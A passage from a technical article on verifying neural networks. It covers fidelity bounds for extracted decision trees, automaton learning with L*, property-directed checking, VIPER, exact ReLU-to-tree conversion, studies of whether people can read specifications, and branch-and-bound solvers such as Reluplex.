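For the drones, H is 200 and ε is 0.021, so the second term is 4.2. This makes the upper bound on the collision probability about 420%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge this and rely on the simulation instead.

The bound is so weak because it treats every disagreement as if it caused a collision. At a rate of 2.1%, a tree and its network disagree about four times in a full episode. If the disagreements were independent, 98.6% of full-length episodes would contain at least one. Most disagreements evidently did no harm, but fidelity doesn't measure harm.

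For the bound to guarantee a collision risk below 1%, the tree would need a fidelity of 99.9965%. The tree model's own risk accounts for 0.3 percentage points, which leaves 0.7 for disagreements with the network. Spread over 200 steps, that allows a disagreement rate of 0.000035, or one in about 28,600 decisions. Larger trees are unlikely to reach that fidelity, since increasing the maximum depth from 15 to 20 questions more than doubled the number of questions and raised fidelity only to 98.3%. Even if a tree had no disagreements on 20,000 independent test decisions, its true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as 0.00015, about four times the permitted rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit would take a larger test set, of about 86,000 decisions, without a single disagreement.

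By the same argument, engineers must measure the disagreement rate over the situations that arise when the system runs from its real starting positions, counting each as often as it occurs. They can use recordings of the network, because a run controlled by the network and one controlled by the rules are identical up to the first disagreement. Random sampling from the whole grid is unsuitable because the drones may rarely visit most positions and spend a lot of time in a few.

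A change in the starting positions can therefore invalidate the measured rate. Farooq and Iqbal state that their results do not cover clustered or adversarial starts. They suggest that users could enter other starting positions in PRISM and repeat the check without training new trees. That would update the tree's risk but not ε. Drones that start in a cluster may spend more time in crowded areas, where most of the disagreements occurred, so users would also have to measure fidelity again. Simulation has the same weakness. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that conclusions from simulation depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent those in operation.

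The number of drones should enter the bound too. Farooq and Iqbal define fidelity for one drone's tree, but a team of five makes five decisions per step, and the two simulations diverge as soon as any one of them differs. The team's disagreement rate can be up to five times the individual rate, or less if several trees tend to err at the same moment. For N drones the bound should therefore be

network's risk ≤ tree's risk + N × H × ε

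With five drones, the last term rises from 4.2 to 21, and the fidelity needed to meet the 1% limit rises to 99.9993%. The published bound doesn't include this factor of five, so it would be correct for a team only if ε were the share of steps at which at least one drone disagrees.

Even the corrected bound covers only the difference between trees and networks. The tree's risk is itself an estimate, because PRISM used statistics for the drones outside each pair. Farooq and Iqbal put the resulting error at no more than 0.08 percentage points per pair. A team of seven has 21 pairs, so the errors could add up to 1.68 points. That is above the 1% limit, although they write that the total would still be well below it. They also propose replacing single probabilities in the model with ranges wide enough to allow for the limited data. They expect this to raise the calculated collision risk from 0.3%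 to about 0.8%, a more cautious figure but still a statistical estimate.

### Learning an automaton by querying the network

Engineers can use the network to correct the surrogate. Researchers developed this approach furthest for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal state, a list of numbers, after each one. The usual surrogate for these networks is an automaton. *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, a review of work since the early 1990s, describes the aim as models that mimic the network "to a satisfactory degree", which is a lower standard than verification requires.

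*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L*, an algorithm published by Dana Angluin in 1987 that learns an automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a given sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the same sequences as the network and, if it doesn't, returns a sequence on which they differ.

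Suppose a network reads sequences of the letters *a* and *b* and should reject any sequence with two *b*s in a row. Membership queries show that the network accepts the empty sequence, "a" and "b". One state is enough to explain these answers, so L* proposes an automaton that accepts everything. The equivalence query returns "bb", which the network rejects. L* now needs separate states for the start and for the position after a first *b*, because adding a *b* is acceptable in the first case but not in the second. A few more membership queries lead to an automaton with three states: no *b* just before, one *b* just before, and permanently rejected. This automaton matches the intended task exactly. But if the network wrongly accepts some long sequences that contain "bb", only another equivalence query can reveal the error.

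Answering a membership query only requires running the network, but equivalence queries are difficult. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) explains that for a general class of recurrent networks that assign probabilities to sequences, no algorithm can always decide whether a network and an automaton are equivalent. Even if the comparison stops at a maximum sequence length, the problem is at least as hard as any that takes exponential time. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) cites work showing that some recurrent networks with limited memory are equivalent to finite automata. An exact automaton may therefore exist, but it could be far too large to find or use.

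Weiss and colleagues approximate the equivalence query with a second, rougher automaton. They divide the network's possible internal states into regions and treat each region as one state, starting with a single region. When the two automata classify a sequence differently, the program runs that sequence on the network. If the L* automaton misclassified it, the program returns the sequence to L* as a counterexample. If the rougher automaton misclassified it, the program splits one of that automaton's regions. The process ends when the two automata classify every sequence the same way.

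Weiss and colleagues note that this agreement does not prove that either automaton matches the network, because both can be wrong in the same way. In 54 experiments with networks trained on small random automata, the program recovered exactly the intended language 36 times. Once, it stopped too early and returned a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

The method was better at exposing faults. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples correctly. Within seconds, the queries revealed that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds. The extracted automaton was of little use, because after three minutes it had 134 states and its accuracy on the training set was close to chance. The fault was still real, because the program had run the network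 on "25.net".

Another network was trained to check whether every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one, and it made no errors on about 44,600 training examples. No finite automaton can do this for unlimited nesting. Each counterexample added one level of nesting to the extracted automaton, up to eight, until the search found an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted. With random sampling as the equivalence check, the automaton reached only two levels in the same time, and no fault was found.

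### Checking a property while learning

If engineers want to check one particular property, they don't need an automaton that matches the network everywhere. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, let the property guide the learning. Their procedure checks that the network accepts only sequences that the property allows:

1. L* proposes an automaton on the basis of membership queries.
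2. A model checker looks for a sequence that the automaton accepts but the property forbids. If it finds one, the program runs the sequence on the network. If the network accepts it too, the program reports a real fault and stops. Otherwise the automaton was wrong, and L* corrects it.
3. If the automaton satisfies the property, the program draws random sequences and looks for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. Any such sequence goes back to L*. If there is none in the sample, the program reports that the property holds.

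In the example with *a* and *b*, the first automaton accepts everything, so the model checker returns "bb" as a counterexample. The network rejects "bb", so the counterexample is a false alarm about the network and is used to correct the automaton. The three-state automaton then satisfies the property, and the program moves on to sampling.

The third step checks only for sequences that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. If there are none, and the property allows every sequence that the automaton accepts, then the network satisfies the property, even if the automaton also accepts sequences that the network rejects. With a proof that no such mismatches exist, the result would be a proof about the network, but random sampling gives only a statistical guarantee.

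Such a guarantee is known as probably approximately correct. Khmelnitsky and colleagues set two limits, ε and γ, both to 0.0005. "Approximately" means that a random sequence has a chance of less than ε of violating the property. "Probably" means that the procedure reaches this conclusion wrongly with a probability of at most γ. The necessary sample size follows from a simple calculation. If a share ε of the sequences shows a difference, a sample of *m* misses all of them with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). The program may have to repeat the check many times, so it allows a failure probability of γ/2 for the first check, γ/4 for the second, and so on, which keeps the total below γ. After *n* earlier checks, this requires

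m = (1/ε) × (ln(1/γ) + (n + 1) × ln 2)

sequences, or about 16,600 for the first check and 29,000 for the tenth.

The guarantee depends on how the program draws its sequences. By default, every letter is equally likely, and the sequence ends after each letter with a fixed probability. With five letters, any particular ten-letter sequence makes up about one in ten million of the sequences of that length, so a network could accept thousands of forbidden ten-letter sequences without violating the guarantee. This may be acceptable if real inputs resemble the random ones. But if a machine sends one of those forbidden sequences every morning, the network will wrongly accept it each time.

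Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared three methods on 138 combinations of a network and a property, with a time limit of ten minutes for each.

| Method | Combinations with a fault found | Average time | Average length of the faulty sequence | Average number of network runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling only | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract an automaton, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
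| Check while learning | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Extracting a good automaton first was by far the slowest approach and found the fewest faults. Checking while learning was the fastest, but it missed faults in at least 13 cases where plain sampling found them. Its advantage is that the faulty sequences it finds are short enough for a person to study, and the automaton sometimes shows a pattern behind them. In one case the network wrongly accepted "abcee", and the letters "abce" formed a loop in the automaton. The researchers repeated the loop up to 100 times, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting sequence. They found patterns of this kind for 81 of the 109 faults.

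A very rough surrogate can be enough to find real faults. In a second experiment, seven networks had learned to recognise possible chains of contact between people, as one might to trace infections. Two-state automata led to a real fault in every network, in 0.4 seconds on average. Extracting a more accurate automaton beforehand took about 11 minutes and led to faulty sequences of the same length. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, class searches for counterexamples as falsification, which is effective at finding bugs but gives no guarantee when it finds none.

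### Correcting the network: the water pump

Counterexamples can also be used to change the network. Borges, Garcez and Lamb (2011), in *Learning and Representing Temporal Knowledge in Recurrent Networks*, did this for a system that controls the water level in a mine. The system tracks whether the methane level is critical, whether the water is high, and whether the pump is on. Six signals switch these states on and off. The safety property is that the pump must never be on while the methane level is critical and the water is high.

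A recurrent network learned the system's behaviour from 1,000 examples taken from an existing description that did not satisfy the property. To extract rules, the researchers ran inputs through the network and recorded which state followed each pairing of state and signal. They grouped identical transitions, dropped rare or low-confidence ones, and wrote the rest as temporal rules such as "if the methane signal switches on, the methane level is critical at the next step".

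A model checker then searched for violations. In the original description, it found a sequence in which the methane level became critical, the water rose, and the pump switched on. Borges and colleagues retrained the network on the same sequence, changed so that the pump stays off at the end. The new rules blocked this case but still failed if the pump was already running when the water rose. After another round of training, the checker found the remaining case, in which the methane level became critical last. The rules extracted after the third correction satisfied the property.

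However, the final check covered the extracted rules, and the extraction had discarded rare and uncertain transitions, one of which could be a violation. Borges and colleagues do not describe a separate test of the network for such transitions, although the system is small enough for one. Three yes-or-no facts give eight states, and with six signals there are only 48 combinations to run. If the network's outputs were rounded to "true" or "false" before they became its next inputs, those 48 runs would show whether the network itself can produce a violation. Without rounding, the network can pass on intermediate values that the 48 runs would not cover.

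The gap is less serious for Borges and colleagues because they were using the network to improve a specification, and the rules were the result they intended to keep.

### Using the tree in place of the network

If the extracted rules control the system in place of the network, a proof about the rules applies to the system's controller. The proof holds even where the rules differ from the network, though those differences can reduce performance.

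An early example is VIPER, an algorithm that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed to turn a network into a decision tree that can take over its job. A simple way to train such a tree is to record what the network does and imitate it. But once the tree makes a mistake, it can end up in situations that the network never encountered, for which it has no examples. VIPER therefore collects examples from the tree's own runs:

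1. Run the network and record each situation and the network's action.
2. Train a tree on these examples.
3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches.
4. Add these examples to the earlier ones and train a new tree, giving more weight to situations where a mistake would be costly.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then keep the tree that performs best.

The weight in step 4 is the difference between the network's estimates of future reward from following its own policy and from taking the worst possible action. If the worst action lowers the expected reward by 0.1 points in one situation and by 50 in another, the second situation is 500 times as likely to appear in the training data. VIPER builds on DAGGER, which considers only whether the actions match. According to Bastani and colleagues, the weighting makes VIPER's trees about ten times smaller,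 although *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that the trees' balance between size and performance could still be improved.

Bastani and colleagues also proved a bound for an idealised version of the algorithm. The tree's total reward falls short of the network's by at most the number of steps times the average training loss, plus a roughly constant term. This resembles the bound for the drones, but the loss measures how much mistakes reduce the reward instead of counting them, so a harmless disagreement adds little. The theorem does not strictly apply to VIPER, because decision trees lack a property that the proof requires.

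The safety proofs do not depend on that theorem, because they concern the finished tree. The most complete one was for a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to keep a ball in play. Bastani and colleagues used a solver to check that a ball starting anywhere in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same result then applies from the ball's new position, so the player never loses. The solver first found a counterexample. Making the paddle slightly longer removed it, so the proof applies to an easier game than the original.

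The other results were narrower. In the standard cart-pole problem, a controller moves a cart to balance a pole. Bastani and colleagues checked safety for only the first ten steps, using a simplified formula for the motion. They separately calculated a region from which the controller would bring the system back to balance. Even with the network replaced, the check still needs an accurate model of the surroundings.

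The strategy also requires a network that a tree can approximate well. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that when the approximation is poor, the extracted tree performs poorly too. The proof may then apply to a controller that performs too poorly to be useful.

Newer work checks trees over longer periods. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) cuts the set of possible starting states into boxes along the tree's splits, so that the tree chooses a single action throughout each box. It then calculates where each box can move in one step, cuts the results the same way, and repeats. The calculation for cart-pole can make the boxes slightly too large, so it can raise false alarms, but a tree it finds safe is proven safe. When a box leaves the safe region, the program traces it back ten steps and starts half of the tree's training runs from there.

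For cart-pole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of a target of 200. On another problem, where a car must gain momentum to climb out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that provably reaches the goal from every permitted starting position. High rewards were a poor guide to safety, since no cart-pole tree with a nearly perfect reward was proved safe for all 200 steps, and one was proved safe for only 27. König and colleagues trained these trees directly instead of extracting them from a network, so rule extraction is unnecessary where direct training works this well.

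### What a rule network costs

*Bern2Edge* (El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a program that prepares neural networks for small devices, where the choice between a network and its rules is a practical matter of hardware. It first trains a compact network to imitate a larger one, then implements it either as a network, with its activation functions stored in tables, or as a set of rules. Each condition in a rule limits a weighted sum of inputs to a range. If several rules apply, the program uses the one that was most reliable in training. A small decision tree handles inputs that no rule covers.

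On census data, the largest of five compact networks was right 84.63% of the time, and its rules were right 82.76% of the time. The rules needed 30 of the chip's multiplication units instead of 301 and took 279 clock cycles instead of 376. For the four smaller networks, the rules still needed fewer multiplication units but were slower than the networks. With 16 neurons in the middle layer, the rules took 183 cycles and the network took 77.

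The rules were also easier to analyse. On data from a gamma-ray telescope, El-Din and colleagues calculated how many correct answers would provably stay the same if every input could shift by 5% of its usual variation. They certified 42.7% of the answers for the rules and 16.0% for the compact network. The figure for the rules may be too high, because the test, as described, checks that no equally or more reliable rule with a different answer can take over, but not whether the input could leave its own rule and pass to a less reliable one or to the decision tree.

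El-Din and colleagues also argue that rules make a change in the data visible, because more inputs then fall outside all the rules. They trained on 2018 income data from California and tested on three other states. Coverage fell from 90.1% to 85.8%, which an operator could notice. But accuracy on the covered inputs also fell, from 80.3% to 76.4%. About three quarters of the wrong answers in the other states were on covered inputs, so the drop in coverage did not identify those individual errors.

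## Can people find faults by reading the rules?

A person reading extracted rules might notice a fault that nobody had thought to check for, as Hara and Watanabe did with two of their circuits. But they had designed the experiment and knew what the formulas should contain. Whether reading works more generally depends on how many rules it takes to describe a network faithfully and how well people understand those rules.

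### Every ReLU network is also a tree

A ReLU network is linear for any fixed pattern of active neurons, so a decision tree can reproduce it exactly by checking which neurons are active and then applying the formula for that pattern. In the braking network, h₁ is active when 2s − g is above 0.5, and h₂ is active when g is greater than s. The tree checks these two conditions in that order, which gives it four branches.

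| h₁ | h₂ | Output y | The car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −0.2 | never |
| off | on | s − g − 0.2 | never, because g is greater than s |
| on | off | 2s − g − 0.7 | if 2s − g is above 0.7 |
| on | on | 3s − 2g − 0.7 | if 3s − 2g is above 0.7 |

Simplifying the table algebraically shows that the car brakes exactly when 2s − g and 3s − 2g are both above 0.7.

The same construction works for deeper networks, because the pattern in the earlier layers determines how each later neuron depends on the inputs. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree, but notes that finding and storing all the pieces is hard. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, give the tree one level per neuron, so each additional neuron can double the number of branches. A network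 with 32 neurons may need 2³² branches, or about 4.3 billion. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, used the same fact in reverse to represent a tree of 2ᴹ end points with only M neurons.

Most of these branches may be unreachable. If a network has two inputs and a single layer of 32 neurons, each neuron switches along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions. With four inputs the maximum is 41,449, and reaching 4.3 billion would take at least 32 inputs. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) use linear programming to find and leave out branches that no input can reach. For a fixed number of inputs, outputs and layers, their trees grow only polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer.

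These exact trees can make automated verification faster. Chang and colleagues converted neural network controllers for cart-pole and for the car in the valley into trees, each in less than a minute. One network for the car had a single hidden neuron and became a tree with three end points. Within 60,000 seconds, their solver could check the network's behaviour over at most 38 steps and the tree's over at most 64. Another method verified the trees up to 21 times faster than the networks in the car problem and up to twice as fast in cart-pole.

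Monke and colleagues save more space by building only the branches that training examples reach. If no example turned both neurons on, their tree for the braking network would lack its fourth branch, so it would not cover s = 0.9 and g = 0.95. Users can add missing branches later. But the tree is exact only where it has a branch, and a reviewer most needs a description of how the network handles inputs unlike the training data.

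### Fidelity against readability

The questions in an exact tree are hard to read because they combine several inputs. A tree that tests one variable at a time is easier to follow but only approximate. The table shows the best such trees for the braking network when inputs are spread evenly and the gap is divided into equal bands.

| Tree | Questions | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| One speed limit for all gaps | 1 | 87% |
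| A speed limit for each of 10 bands of gap | 19 | 98.6% |
| A speed limit for each of 100 bands | 199 | 99.9% |
| Exact conditions combining speed and gap | 2 | 100% |

For this network with two inputs, reducing the disagreement to a tenth takes about ten times as many questions. Few reviewers would read the roughly 1,800 questions in each of the drone trees. The exact version isn't necessarily easier to read, because a single question about a 784-pixel picture can contain 784 coefficients.

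Monke and colleagues acknowledge that people will struggle to interpret their trees directly. They instead use the formula at the end of a branch to calculate how much each input contributed to an output. At s = 0.9 and g = 0.3, the speed contributes 1.8, the gap −0.3 and the constant −0.7, which add up to an output of 0.8. This explains one decision exactly, but a reviewer looking for an unknown fault would first have to choose input values that expose it.

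### Experiments with readers

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) pointed out that research on predictive models has concentrated on accuracy and paid comparatively little attention to whether people can understand the models. Research on formal methods has also paid little attention to this question. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from the previous decade that called temporal logic specifications interpretable, none of which had tested this on people other than their own authors.

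Siu and colleagues ran such a test with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The task was based on capture the flag, played on a grid, where the blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red players. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification that limited what blue could do. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey it. An invented example is "blue reaches the flag within 20 steps and never comes next to a red player". This doesn't guarantee a win, because blue could pick up the flag and never go home.

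On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so approving all of them would have scored about 50%. Participants usually approved both the valid specifications and those that allowed blue to lose. In a safety review, wrongly approving a specification is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

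Participants saw the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, with the format varying from question to question. They tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their scores. This is evidence against the idea that the tree format alone makes a specification readable.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve the results by making people work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications in a similar game as valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50%. One group just answered. The other two had to draw three winning runs before calling a specification valid, or one losing run before calling it invalid, and one of these groups also learned whether its runs obeyed the specification. The groups scored 62%, 66% and 67%, with no significant difference between them,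 although drawing the runs roughly doubled the time taken. The tendency to approve invalid specifications was not significant this time. One participant's sensible strategy was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught and see whether the specification would stop it.

These tasks are harder in one respect than reading a decision tree extracted from a network, because a specification allows many different plans while a tree gives one output for each input. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the easier skill of predicting what a network will do. The study divided 43 people into three groups. One could only read a tree extracted from the network, another could rewrite the rules, and the third could rewrite them with suggestions from a program. The network then followed the rewritten rules. For each of 20 cases per task, participants predicted the network's output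 first without seeing the tree and then with it in view. The table gives the share of correct predictions for the first two groups.

| Task | Read only: without tree | Read only: with tree | Rewrote rules: without tree | Rewrote rules: with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6% | 77.1% | 80.6% | 87.5% |
| House price | 61.6% | 61.9% | 82.5% | 89.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5% | 74.4% | 89.2% | 92.8% |

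For house prices, seeing the tree hardly helped people who could read it but not edit it. Low fidelity probably wasn't the reason, because the trees matched the networks on about 97% of cases in Chen and colleagues' analysis of the editing sessions. If the read-only trees were equally faithful, anyone who followed one step by step would have scored far above 62%.

Rewriting the rules seems to have helped a great deal, but these participants were predicting a network that followed their own ideas. The rewritten networks were also less accurate, getting 59.8% of the original network's training data right, compared with 78.9% for the networks in the read-only group. A reviewer assessing a finished network can't change it to make it easier to predict.

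One reader in the read-only group objected that an extra bedroom lowered the predicted price of a house. Reviewers hope for observations like this, but the experiment scored predictions and did not establish whether such objections pointed to real mistakes. The most direct test would be to plant a fault in a network and ask people to find it in the extracted rules, which none of the three experiments did. The existing results suggest that untrained readers would miss many faults, and that experts' confidence would be a poor guide to whether they had found them all.

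### A close match can miss what matters

Even a careful reader can find only what the surrogate contains. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict people's medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. This linear surrogate had an R² (the share of variation a model accounts for) of 0.92 when compared with the network's predictions, which looks like a close match. But on the true costs, the network scored 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67. The surrogate also did worse than a linear formula fitted directly to the true costs, which scored 0.78.

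This can happen because errors add up. If the network's prediction is 1,000 dollars too low and the surrogate's is another 1,000 lower, the surrogate is off by 2,000. R² is based on squared errors, so that error counts four times as much as the network's. The surrogate missed only a small part of the network's behaviour, but that part included what made the network better than a linear model, and it could also have included a fault.

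A second experiment, on California house prices, shows that a surrogate with the same fidelity can be either more or less accurate than the network. The surrogate had an R² of about 0.65 relative to the network both in the middle-income districts where the network had been trained and in the highest-income districts. It predicted true prices worse than the network in the middle-income districts and better in the highest-income ones. Eshbaugh's surrogates were linear formulas, whereas a set of rules can also fit nonlinear relationships. The insurance result is therefore a reason for caution about fidelity scores, but it can't be used to estimate how often extracted rules fail.

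### Changing the network to test a rule

A stricter test is to change the network and see whether the rule still describes it. The rule "the car brakes exactly when 2s − g is above 0.7" uses only h₁, and it agrees with the braking network on more than 99% of evenly spread inputs. If an engineer disables h₂, the network matches the rule exactly. If the engineer disables h₁ instead, the car never brakes. This is evidence that the rule describes the part of the network that determines most of its braking decisions, which the fidelity score alone could not show.

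Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, applied this kind of test to much larger networks. A tabular foundation model receives a table in which some rows have labels, such as patients with known diagnoses, and predicts the labels of the remaining rows without further training. Biloš and colleagues accept a simple rule as a faithful surrogate for such a model if it meets four conditions:

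1. Its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's, on average over the datasets.
2. Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's.
3. Its answers agree with the model's well beyond chance, with a score of at least 0.8 on a standard scale (Cohen's kappa).
4. It still holds when they alter the model so that only the components named in the rule keep working.

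The rule for a model called TabPFNv2 is a vote in which each labelled row counts towards its own label, weighted by the attention that the model gives that row in one late layer. The rule for TabICLv2 averages the internal representations of the labelled rows in each class and picks the class whose average is closest to the new row. The first rule met all the conditions on 40 of 49 datasets and the second on 43. The best rule for a third model, Mitra, was also a vote, but it failed the second condition because its accuracy was 4.5 points away from the model's.

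In another intervention, Biloš and colleagues made TabPFNv2 attend equally to every row in that layer. Its accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. The layer is therefore necessary for the model's predictions, but this result does not show that the vote alone determines them. Later layers may also contribute when there are many classes.

The researchers also used the rules to find weaknesses. If TabPFNv2 works like a vote, changing the labels of the rows that receive the most attention should cause wrong predictions, and it did. Because these rules describe how a model turns its internal values into an answer, and aren't if-then rules about the inputs, a doctor couldn't use them to check whether the model treats high blood pressure sensibly. But they are short enough to read and specific enough to suggest where to look for faults.

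### Should the model have been readable from the start?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against explaining opaque models after the fact when the stakes are high. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere, and the people relying on it may not know where. She recommended training a readable model instead, and disputed the common assumption that this reduces accuracy, particularly when the data consist of meaningful variables.

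Exact trees avoid the errors, but they are usually as hard to read as the network. The insurance example supports Rudin's argument, since the linear model trained directly on the costs beat the one extracted from the network. The cart-pole and valley trees that König and colleagues trained without any network also support it.

Other results favour training a network first and then extracting a tree from it. On Craven's heart data, the extracted trees were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data. Chang and colleagues cite research in which soft decision trees, whose questions can combine several inputs, performed better when they were learned from a network than when they were learned directly. This may be because a network can label as many extra examples as the tree needs. In these cases people would still use the readable model, and the network would only be used to train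 it.

Rudin's advice helps less when the reviewer receives a finished network, or when the network processes camera images, a task for which nobody knows how to write a good short set of rules. The reviewer can still use an imperfect surrogate to look for faults and test each suspected fault on the network, as the searches with automata did. But the danger Rudin describes returns if the reviewer finds nothing suspicious in the rules and concludes that the network is safe.

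### Reading less, or at a different level of detail

An auditor can read less by checking only the branches that bear on a safety requirement. For the requirement to brake when the speed is at least 0.8 and the gap is at most 0.4, only one of the four branches in the exact tree is relevant, the one with h₁ on and h₂ off.

With an approximate tree, the auditor would need to know the fidelity within the chosen branches. A tree with 98% fidelity overall could be wrong about every input in a branch that receives 2% of them, and TREPAN tends to expand such rare branches late. An auditor could instead expand the dangerous branches first, generating extra inputs for them. But this requires knowing in advance which branches are dangerous, so this kind of audit is less likely to reveal a fault that nobody expected.

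Bayani and Mitsch (2020), in *Fanoos*, present a program that lets users ask questions about a network and then request a more or less detailed answer. A user can ask when the network does something, what it does in a given situation, or in what circumstances a combination of inputs and outputs occurs. The program answers in four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into boxes and calculate an interval that must contain the network's output for each box.
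2. Discard the boxes that can't match the question, and cut the others into smaller ones where more precision is needed.
3. Describe the remaining boxes with terms from a prepared vocabulary, such as "close to the target position". If no term fits a box, give its numerical limits.
4. If the user wants a different level of detail, change settings such as the size of the boxes or how readily they merge, and produce a new description.

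Suppose a user asks when the braking network might not brake. With boxes 0.5 wide in each direction, the intervals are so loose that the answer covers every speed and gap. With boxes 0.25 wide, the answer excludes four of the 16 boxes. Three of those four cover speeds of at least 0.75 and gaps of at most 0.75, which proves that the car always brakes there.

The answer includes every situation in which the car doesn't brake, but may also include some in which it does. For someone looking for faults, false alarms are better than omissions because they can be tested on the network. If users add "usually" to a question, the program relies on random samples and gives no such guarantee. Bayani and Mitsch demonstrated the system on a controller that balances a double pendulum and on a model that predicts how busy a computer's processor is.

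The vocabulary of the rules affects what a reader can notice. Bayani and Mitsch suggest that a term such as "high" could mean the top 10% of values in a sample. If the sample comes mostly from city traffic, "high speed" might begin at 50 km/h, and a reviewer thinking of motorways would misunderstand a correct answer.

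## What can model checkers and solvers prove without extracted rules?

Engineers who can state a requirement precisely don't need to extract rules, because a program can check the requirement against the network itself. The requirement may cover a single run of the network, such as "if the car is fast and close, the output is 'brake'", or a whole system over time, such as "the car never hits the one in front", where the network's decisions affect its later inputs. A car whose network passes the single-run check could still crash on a wet road, because the network's formulas contain nothing about tyres or stopping distances.

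### How a solver settles a property of a ReLU network

A complete solver searches for a counterexample so thoroughly that finding none amounts to a proof. One property of the braking network is "if the gap exceeds the speed by at least 0.2, the car does not brake". A solver could prove it in four steps:

1. Negate the property. The solver looks for a speed and a gap between 0 and 1 for which g − s is at least 0.2 and y is above zero.
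2. Bound each neuron. Under these conditions s is at most 0.8 and g is at least 0.2. The sum inside h₂, g − s, is at least 0.2, so this neuron is always on. The sum inside h₁, 2s − g − 0.5, could lie anywhere between −1.5 and 0.9, so h₁ is undecided. The largest h₁ and the smallest h₂ give an upper limit for y of 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.5, which doesn't rule out braking.
3. Tighten the bounds. If the sum z inside an undecided neuron lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, then ReLU(z) is at most *u*(z − *l*)/(*u* − *l*). Here this means that h₁ is at most 0.375(2s − g + 1). Unlike a fixed limit of 0.9, this formula keeps the connection between h₁ and the inputs, and it lowers the upper limit for y to 0.2.
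4. Split the undecided neuron into two cases. If h₁ is off, y is at most −0.4. If it is on, y equals 3s − 2g − 0.7, which is at most −0.3. Neither case allows a positive y, so the property is true.

The solver disproves the broader property "if the gap is at least as large as the speed, the car does not brake". In the case where h₁ is on, it finds the input s = 0.9 and g = 0.9, which gives y = 0.2. The car brakes, so the solver returns this input as a counterexample.

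This method is called branch and bound. Since the problem is co-NP-complete, the number of cases can still grow exponentially, but good bounds often settle a case before the solver has split all the neurons. Some solvers split the input ranges instead, which works well when there are few inputs.

Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, an influential early solver, in 2017. Reluplex first finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints, even if some neurons' outputs don't match their inputs. It then repairs these neurons one at a time, and considers a neuron's active and inactive cases separately only if repeated repairs fail. Its successor, Marabou, appeared in 2019.

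Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for which Gopinath and colleagues later extracted rules. Each of its 45 networks uses five numbers about the two aircraft to score five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. One of the ten original properties is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 checks.

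These checks originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three solvers have settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47. One of the three solvers, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of the proofs. Splitting accounts for much of this success. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that looks for counterexamples and calculates bounds but never splits, settled only 92 of the 186.

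### What the competition shows about size and reliability

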